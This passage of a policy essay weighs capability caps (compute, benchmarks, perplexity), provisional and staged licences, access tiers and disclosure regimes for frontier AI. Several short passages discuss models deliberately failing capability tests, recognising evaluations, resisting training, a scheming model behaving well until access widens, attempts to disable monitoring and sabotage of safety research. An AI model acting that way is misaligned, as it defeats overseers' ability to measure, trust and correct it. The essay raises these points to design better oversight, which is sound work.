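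Neither proposal is a strict inability cap, because both let a developer cross the capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. Beyond the threshold, the developer would rely on monitoring and other restrictions, so it would again have to show that its model is safe. That may be easier than showing a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, because the developer would have to show that people can tell what the model is doing. A developer might still fail to show this today, since OpenAI's own evidence is that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.

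### Choosing a yardstick

A cap needs a measure of capability. Regulators and developers have four main candidates:

| Yardstick | When the developer knows the figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms, later training and tools |
| Benchmark batteries | After training, or on unfinished versions | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out |
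| Task length | After training, or on unfinished versions | Fields that the tasks do not cover |
| Perplexity | During training | Reasoning and other gains made after pre-training |

#### Training compute

Compute is the number of operations a training run uses. A developer can calculate it in advance, and inspectors can check it against the chips and electricity used. But algorithms improve, so the same compute produces a stronger model each year.

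Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and each year developers get three times as much out of each operation as they did the year before (an assumed figure, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). After t years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have needed 10^26 × 3^t operations when the law passed. After three years, that is 2.7 × 10^27 operations, or 27 times the cap, even though the law hasn't changed.

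To hold the real limit steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by the end of the third year, halving it roughly every seven and a half months. As the cap fell, training runs that reached it would cost less, and the rule would cover more companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules triggered by compute may go out of date quickly and be hard to update. They propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. That would settle who has to comply, but a government that wanted a cap would still have to decide what those companies may not build.

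#### Benchmarks and task length

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what a regulator cares about. A set of them could cover virology, hacking and the ability to evade oversight, but models soon outgrow them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models reach near-maximum scores on a benchmark almost as soon as researchers introduce it, and then someone writes a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. A cap written as a score on one test would have to move to another test every year or two.

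METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put tasks from three benchmarks on a common scale based on how long each takes a human expert. The easiest take seconds and the hardest take hours. A model's rating is the length of task that it completes about half the time. Legislators would easily understand a limit such as "no model that can do a week's work alone". But many of the tasks come from software work, so the rating is a poor guide to a model's abilities in biology. METR also cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

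#### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

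and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains.

If a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04. The log-perplexity is therefore 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

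Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. He gave OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once models scored below 0.8. He expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

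Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A cap on perplexity has two advantages over a cap on compute. First, a developer can track perplexity during training and stop the run as the model nears the limit. Second, better algorithms lower perplexity, so the threefold yearly gain in the example above would not erode the cap. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, making the second point in a personal capacity.

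### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists several problems. Developers test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. The first model's score looks better, but both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well.

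Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this distortion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers may need to report their results this way. Microsoft has already scored its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test data and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the companies use the same tokens, but OpenAI had to give Microsoft access to the data, which is OpenAI's internal code. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify the scores. A government laboratory could keep its own secret test text, which would also stop developers from training on it.

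The more serious gap is that perplexity tracks pre-training alone. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let GPT-5.2 through. (A change in the way OpenAI splits text into tokens may account for some of the flatness.)

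Perplexity also has no direct connection to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki concedes that no one could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could see that a model was about to pass 0.70 without knowing what abilities it would gain.

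The last problem Pachocki raises is that some of the data is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models near the floor, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to go with larger gains in intelligence.

#### Capability has no natural unit

The problem with the floor is part of a wider problem with every measure here. Scores can usually rank models, but they can't measure the distance between them. The drop in log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.91 is the same size as the drop from 0.76 to 0.68, but nobody knows whether the two drops represent equal gains in ability or whether one gain is ten times the other. Similarly, a pupil who scores 80 on an exam is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 40, but it makes little sense to call her twice as good.

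To enforce a fixed cap, a regulator only needs to know which side of the line a model is on, so a measure that ranks models by capability is enough. A ranking works much less well for limits that move. OpenAI's 2023 idea of a maximum yearly rate of capability growth needs a scale with equal steps, because otherwise the rule could allow a huge leap one year and forbid a trivial one the next. Similarly, a regulator that raised an evolving cap by what looked like a small amount could be permitting a very large jump.

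Limits "relative to people" are even harder to define, because models already outperform experts at some kinds of work and fail at others that most adults find easy. Any single measure of how much smarter a model is than people would depend on how the regulator weighted the kinds of work, and perplexity doesn't help in choosing the weights.

### Whether inability still holds

Until about ten years ago, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI could not. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has such stable, well-understood limitations, and that there is a real chance models will soon have almost any given human skill. If he is right, developers in any field will not be able to argue for long that their models are too weak to cause catastrophe. Their own findings suggest that in some fields they already cannot.

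Capping capability is weakest as an option in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the level above High in its risk framework. The company cannot argue that Astra is too weak to do serious damage, and relies on restricting who can use the model's full abilities.

Whether a model is too weak to help someone build a biological weapon depends on the weapon and on who wants it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the company's stricter Level 3 protections, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make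 something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Neither finding proves that the model could provide this help, but a developer making an inability argument has to show that its model can't.

The argument that models are too weak to cause catastrophe still holds for novel weapons, though narrowly. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. But it said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

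AI research is another field where developers may soon be unable to argue that their models are safe because they are too weak to cause catastrophe. Pachocki wrote that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and that a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training was conceivable as soon as 2027.

#### Withdrawing models or capping by domain

A strict cap would therefore apply to models already released. If the law required models to be unable to cause catastrophe in any field, and regulators took the finding about Claude Opus 4 at face value, they would have to withdraw that model and presumably most of the stronger ones released since. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has already called for something like this in one case. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes his demand that OpenAI remove GPT-6 Astra from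 public use if the company cannot guarantee safety and monitor the model effectively.

Withdrawing models would be expensive for the businesses that depend on them, and it would take tools away from people who defend computer networks. It also wouldn't recover stolen copies. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies.

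The effect of a cap depends on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are early warnings, and a model can cross one without being able to kill a million people. A cap aimed only at harm on that scale might leave every current model on sale, but developers would then have to argue that their models are unable to cause a far more extreme event, for which they have few tests.

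Separate caps for each domain would be less drastic. A model with no limit on its mathematical ability could be sold as a research assistant, provided that it couldn't write working attacks on power grids. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrow version for automated AI research. The government would specify when such research is likely to pose severe risks, and would give companies incentives to move resources into safer work after that point. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing this research outweigh the drawbacks.

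Domain caps depend on a developer being able to hold back one ability while the others advance. Pachocki thinks that new abilities in fields as different as hacking and mathematics emerge from the same improvement in prediction. If he is right, a developer would have to remove the forbidden skill after training or block it with filters. But a filter leaves the skill in the model, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

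### How a cap leaks

Even a well-placed cap depends on tests that find everything a model can do. Developers often discover how to get more out of a model long after they have trained it. GPT-4's skill with step-by-step reasoning led OpenAI to train for it deliberately, which produced modern reasoning models. A regulator that tested GPT-4 in early 2023 could not have measured what later methods would get out of a model with much the same pre-training.

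Models that recognise tests cause a different problem here than they do for arguments about good behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would look exactly like one that couldn't hack. Training on stand-in tasks should make deliberate failure harder to keep up, but Pachocki expects models to become more aware of training as well as of evaluation. A model that knew why it was being trained might be able to resist the training.

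Tools added later can also raise a system's capabilities above the cap. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that AI systems' capabilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing used to run it. A company could train a model below the cap and get approval, then connect it to a code editor and a database of known security flaws and run a thousand copies at once. The model would be unchanged, but the whole system might be well above the cap.

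The usual way to allow for improvements after testing is to set the cap below the capability level that worries the regulator. If better methods and tools typically add a year's worth of progress, the cap has to be a year's progress below that level. That would put even more of the models already on sale over the cap.

### Whether anyone could enforce a cap

The proposals of late 2026 leave out most of what a regulator would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. InfoCom adds that they left the role of governments open. Reuters found no account of how developers would measure Pachocki's milestone or who would verify that they had reached it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes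 Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic has been no more precise. It prefers capability evaluations to perplexity, but thezvi complained that it had not named a concrete alternative. A call for an industry-wide slowdown also does not bind the company that makes it. Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

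Anthropic's record also shows how a company can change its thresholds. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete reports that when Claude Opus 4 reached the third, Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked.

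An outside enforcer would help. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to block deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's lobbying has been weaker. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, complained that the only bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would limit the government to blocking models that posed imminent catastrophic harm.

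The US government has already improvised a cap once. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He called the method awkward. An export law sets no capability threshold for officials to apply, and companies cannot know in advance which models the government will stop.

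Public opinion favours some kind of limit. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. He thinks an AI bill could probably find 60 votes in the Senate. However, a statutory cap would face the same likely veto as a law that refuses permission, so it is unlikely before 2029. A voluntary agreement to publish perplexity scores is much more plausible, since OpenAI and Microsoft have begun publishing them. It would help a future regulator choose a threshold, but it would not stop anyone from training a stronger model. A cap that covered other countries would also need a way for governments to verify one another's compliance.

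If developers agreed on a first limit, they would probably set it above the capability of their current models. A limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, for example, would apparently not restrict any model OpenAI now sells, including those with abilities that OpenAI rates as Critical. It would prevent the next jump in capability, which has some value, but it would not be an inability cap, because it would still allow models that can already cause serious harm.

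### The example application under a cap

The developer that can defend only a yearly risk "below 1 in 100" probably has no convincing inability argument for at least one kind of catastrophe, since a convincing argument would usually support a much lower figure. Under a strict cap, the regulator therefore forbids the model. The developer can still train a weaker model that stays under the cap and sell it without having to estimate its yearly risk.

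Capping capability by domain might let the company keep more of its work. Suppose its tests show convincingly that the model can't help make biological weapons, and nearly all the remaining doubt concerns cyberattacks. The company could try to remove the model's hacking skills and apply again, though it would have to show that nobody could easily restore them.

OpenAI's approach would let the original model go ahead if the company could show that people can still monitor it. The company would not have to show a risk below 1 in 10,000. Under Amodei's approach, the regulator would ask whether the safeguards had kept pace with the model's capabilities, but the same application could pass or fail until somebody specifies how good the safeguards have to be.

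## Provisional and staged approval

A regulator that doubts a model's safety could allow only limited use at first. Provisional approval gives the developer temporary, conditional permission before it has all the required evidence. The regulator then widens, renews or withdraws the permission, depending on what happens. Staged approval does the same in several steps, each allowing more users or more kinds of use.

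### The case for starting small

Some evidence about a model appears only when people use it. Clymer and colleagues raise two concerns about testing, rare inputs and determined attackers. Both arise after release, so a regulator that forbids all use will never see them.

Limiting use should also limit harm. Suppose the hypothetical application's entire yearly risk of 1 in 100 comes from customers misusing the model, and that this risk is proportional to use. If the regulator permits 1% of the planned use, the yearly risk falls to 1 in 10,000, which meets the rule.

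Provisional or staged approval gives the company some revenue and the regulator records of real use that it would not get by refusing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, compares this with medicine, where laboratories keep inventing drugs but have to test them before pharmacies can sell them. The comparison supports slowing release while development continues, which would not protect against a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

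Provisional approval has a forerunner in AI policy. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. Companies made such promises voluntarily, though regulators could enforce them. A provisional licence would add a date by which the developer must submit more evidence.

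### What a provisional licence would contain

The terms below are an illustration, written for the invented application.

| Term | What the licence might specify |
|---|---|
| Permitted users | 50 named companies and universities, whose staff prove their identity |
| Permitted uses | Software and scientific work on the developer's own servers; no copies of the weights, and no work on designing new models |
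| Expiry | 12 months, after which the permission lapses unless the regulator renews it |
| Monitoring | Logs of all use, automatic checks for dangerous requests, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Theft of the weights, an attempt by the model to disable its monitoring, or a customer who gets past the safeguards against weapons work |
| Evidence owed by renewal | Results of named experiments, with a deadline for each |

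An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the permission lapses after 12 months, the developer has to persuade the regulator to renew it. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to make the case for withdrawing a product that people already rely on.

The regulator and the company should agree on the triggers in advance, because after an incident the company will have a strong incentive to call it minor. The triggers also need to be events much smaller and more frequent than a catastrophe. The regulator learns more from a single attempt by the model to switch off its monitoring than from months of ordinary use, even though the attempt harms nobody.

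A year without accidents would not be enough evidence for renewal. If the regulator permits 10,000 of the million risky tasks a year in the example and none goes wrong, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At full scale, that would still allow up to 300 disasters a year. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as proof that its researchers can identify deliberately deceptive models by looking inside them.

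### How accelerated approval worked for drugs

Drug regulators have run a system like this for more than 30 years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally asks for trials showing that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

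Many confirmatory trials have been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that companies still had trials to finish for 104 of the 278 drug applications that the FDA had given accelerated approval. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its planned completion date.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without that proof. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided.

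Even a failed trial does not end an approval quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and FDA staff proposed withdrawal the next year, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress responded to such problems by allowing the FDA to require that a company start the confirmatory trial before approval and by shortening the withdrawal procedure.

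An AI regulator could copy both reforms, but AI has no known equivalent of the confirmatory drug trial, which can count how many patients survive. Nobody knows which experiment would confirm that a very capable model is safe, and no surrogate measurement has a known relationship to catastrophe. A developer could therefore finish every promised experiment, and the regulator could renew its licence, without either learning much more about the risk.

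### Staged releases so far

AI companies already stage some releases. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026. It expanded access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

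OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and which of its abilities they could use. On 3 September it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities at first, and it would expand access through a programme called Daybreak.

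These releases limit who may use a model and for what, but they have no expiry date, and the companies do not have to give anyone further evidence before widening access. OpenAI's plan to go from selected organisations to millions of subscribers within days left little time to learn from the early users.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Which models count depends on a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, and Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that Trump withdrew it over concerns about competition with Chinese models. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes.

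The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order and that month's export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models together amount to de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. With a provisional licence, a company would at least know in advance what could make it lose its permission and what evidence would restore it.

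### Access tiers tied to capability

A regulator could sort models into tiers and attach conditions to each. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three:

- Tier 1 is for learning. Anyone can use these deliberately weak models, even anonymously, and can download the weights.
- Tier 2 is for research and business. Users register and prove their identity, and the controls tighten as the models get stronger.
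- Tier 3 is for frontier models. Only vetted organisations get access, with full logs, and the developer can cut them off at any time. The public cannot download the weights.

Above Tier 3 is a ceiling that no developer should cross on any terms.

An independent body would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The model would go into the highest tier that any one rating indicates. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A model at level 3 or 4 would tend to be placed in Tier 3 even with modest test scores.

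Toh and Jain propose that a model whose developer has not shown it is safe should get the narrowest access its tier allows, or that the regulator should provisionally place it one tier higher until the evidence arrives. This would work well for a mid-sized model. Frontier models are the hardest cases, and they are already in the top tier, so the only remaining step is to give fewer users access.

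Some people would never allow open weights for frontier models, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model made by Meta, using less than $200 of computing. Any provisional approval would also have to exclude open weights, because withdrawing it would not recall the copies.

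### Amodei's plan for law

Access tiers regulate customers, whereas Amodei's proposals of 30 November would also regulate what the developer does with its own model. According to Diario TI, the proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and part of it would link training and deployment to capability thresholds.

A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private testers would then test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic had proposed similar testing in June, modelled on aviation, and wanted the government to be able to block a release and also to reverse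 one, as a provisional licence would require.

Licensed testers would add capacity that the government lacks, but they may compete for developers' business, and a tester known for failing models could lose customers. In the June proposal, the government would inspect the testers and authorise them against set standards. It would also help if the regulator, rather than the developer, chose who tested each model.

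Amodei would also put evaluators inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as outside teams with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government examiners who supervise the largest banks from inside. An embedded evaluator could notice that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

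Amodei's plan has most of the parts of a provisional licence, but it lacks, at least in the published accounts, an expiry date and a list of the evidence a developer must still provide. So once a model had passed, the regulator would have to find a reason to stop it.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

The most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei says models cannot yet do this alone but could in the near future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

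Under the proposal, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. In the meantime, people could study the new model before relying on its work. Anthropic has started a shorter trial of its own:

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Who can lengthen it | A qualified government agency | Anthropic |
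| Which models | Those much more capable than earlier ones | Any that advance the frontier |
| Work that can go on | Safety work | Alignment, security and other safety work |
| Force | Binding on all frontier companies | An experiment that Anthropic can end |

If each generation has to wait before it helps with the next, the wait limits how fast the cycle can run. Even if all other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's 14-day trial would therefore do little to slow an extremely fast cycle. It also does little now. If generations come six months apart, 14 days adds less than 8% to the time between them, and less in practice because staff can keep working with the previous model.

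A law would need to define "much more capable", and existing measures can't do that precisely. A company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the law's requirements. Someone also has to draw the line between safety work and capability work, and an experiment on how a model follows instructions can serve both. Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody outside can audit it. Embedded evaluators could check if they can see what staff use the model for.

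### Audit laws in the states

State legislators have begun with audits. Illinois's SB 315 imposes duties similar to New York's and adds outside audits. Anthropic counts SB 315 among the transparency laws it helped pass. An auditor can find that a company broke its own safety framework, but the law sets no acceptable level of risk, and a bad audit does not by itself stop a company from training or selling a model.

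Under California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify models that met their standards. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence in court if someone sued over injury or property damage.

Rewarding certified companies with protection from lawsuits is the weak part of the design. It is dangerous when nobody knows how to certify a very capable model, because victims would lose a legal remedy because of a guess. Amodei instead wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with every safety rule, and thezvi strongly agrees.

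### Where provisional approval is weak

#### Harm that nobody can undo

Withdrawing approval works when the early harm is small, but it can't recover stolen weights. Limiting the number of customers barely changes the chance of theft. It also does little about the risk that a model escapes human control, since one copy with access to the right systems might be enough.

A scheming model that understood its approval was provisional would also have a reason to behave well until the regulator widened its access, so the provisional period could become another test that the model recognises.

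#### Use inside the company

A licence that restricts only customers doesn't cover the company's own staff, who often have the most powerful version of a model and the fewest safeguards. Amodei's plan covers training and internal use, which is its biggest advantage over access tiers. But its exemption for safety work would let alignment researchers run a new model inside the company from the first day of the wait, which could give a misaligned model the chance to sabotage their research. The regulator could require the researchers to keep the model on isolated computers during the wait.

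#### Provisional approval that never ends

The record of accelerated approval suggests that many provisional licences would become permanent by default. Customers build products on a model within months, and they would lobby against a withdrawal. A licence that expires automatically is less likely to become permanent, especially if it gives customers a fixed period to switch to another model. Even so, regulators can keep renewing it every year in return for a few more promises from the developer.

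Companies might also meet the paperwork requirements without reducing the danger. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and keeps a separate policy of its own.

#### Evaluators who see less than promised

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly because protecting trade secrets makes access burdensome and awkward. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic, for commercial reasons, withheld much of the evidence behind METR's finding about faster progress. METR could publish its conclusion, but readers cannot check it without that evidence.

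The law could fix some of this by treating evaluators more like bank examiners, who have a legal right to see a bank's books and a legal duty to keep them secret. Evaluators who work by invitation have neither, and a company that dislikes their conclusions can end their access.

### Political prospects

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By September, however, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block models. Still, Terry (2026) reported in December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that his latest proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

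Opponents of this approach object for different reasons. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Critics on this side suspect that big companies want rules that keep small ones out. Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2026), that the rules Anthropic has favoured often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Such exemptions address the concern about start-ups, but not the concern that the largest companies will help to write their own tests. Representative Greg Casar, who proposed the superintelligence ban with Sanders, objects from the other side that slowing down is not enough.

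Anthropic's position has also shifted. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Yet Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws.

Trump would probably veto a binding federal licence, as he would a cap, since InfoCom reports that he cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. The parts of a licence have a better chance of becoming law separately. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists audits, risk reviews and third-party evaluations among the commitments. Congress will find it easier to make these compulsory than to introduce an expiry date,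 which no company has volunteered for.

### A one-year licence for the example application

Provisional approval that limits use reduces only the risk from customers, so it may not be enough for a developer that can defend only "below 1 in 100". Permitting 1% of the planned use would meet the 1 in 10,000 rule only if all the risk came from customers. Suppose the developer attributes 0.8 percentage points of the 1% to misuse by customers, and 0.2 to theft or loss of control. Cutting use to a hundredth reduces the first figure to 0.008 and leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 0.208%, or about 1 in 480.

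This is about a fifth of the risk from full release, but still about 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The regulator can lower the risk by requiring better security and stricter limits on internal use before the licence starts. It probably can't reach the limit that way, because the developer would again have to prove how much each measure helps. If the regulator grants the licence anyway, it accepts a year of higher risk in exchange for evidence that may not come.

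## Allowing release with the risk disclosed

A government could also let developers release models that nobody can show to be safe, on condition that they publish what they know about the risk and answer for any harm they cause. Most American law on frontier AI now works this way, as does the White House's September 2026 agreement with six companies.

### Why permission should not depend on proof

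Supporters point first to AI's potential benefits. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the fields the legislature expected AI to advance. If regulators block a model for many years until someone can prove it safe, and it turns out to have been harmless, people who needed a new medicine will have waited unnecessarily.

Supporters also argue that rivals would build the same models anyway, so a company or country that stopped would lose its influence without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against stopping alone. It is weaker against a national law, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and one statute could cover them all. The argument still applies to foreign developers, chiefly Chinese ones. The title of Rubenstein's (2026) essay, *The Myth of Inevitability*, shows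 that he rejects such arguments, and he thinks American states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

The third argument is that the science of AI risk is too young to show that a model is safe enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with older industries. Regulators can quantify the risk of a nuclear plant because they focus on damage to the reactor core, and drug trials measure health effects defined in advance. The dangers of AI are broader and vaguer. To estimate the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, an assessor would have to know which steps it speeds up, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and whether its safeguards would stop a thief who retrained it. Karnofsky thinks it may be impossible to get solid answers until models that clearly pose the danger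 exist, and that mature risk management could take decades.

Karnofsky therefore finds it unrealistic either to delay AI until risk management matures or to leave AI unrestricted in the meantime. He recommends that AI companies develop safety policies the way technology companies develop products, by releasing a rough version, trying it on real models and fixing its faults. Google DeepMind called its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework exploratory and expected it to change a good deal. Karnofsky suggests that critics worry less about thin justifications and more about how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

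Karnofsky argues for releasing safety policies early, which doesn't imply that companies should release dangerous models early. A company could revise its policy every month while withholding its strongest model. But his argument counts against a law that fixes the required evidence now, before anyone knows what good evidence looks like.

Learning by revision also works only if people notice the mistakes and survive them. If customers find a way around a filter, the developer can fix the filter within days. But as Clymer pointed out, developers can't learn by trial and error with a system capable of taking over. Karnofsky concedes that by the time researchers have dangerous models to study, the risks may already be significant. Revision therefore works well against small-scale misuse but poorly against the catastrophes that an affirmative safety requirement exists to prevent.

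### Regulating the company instead of the model

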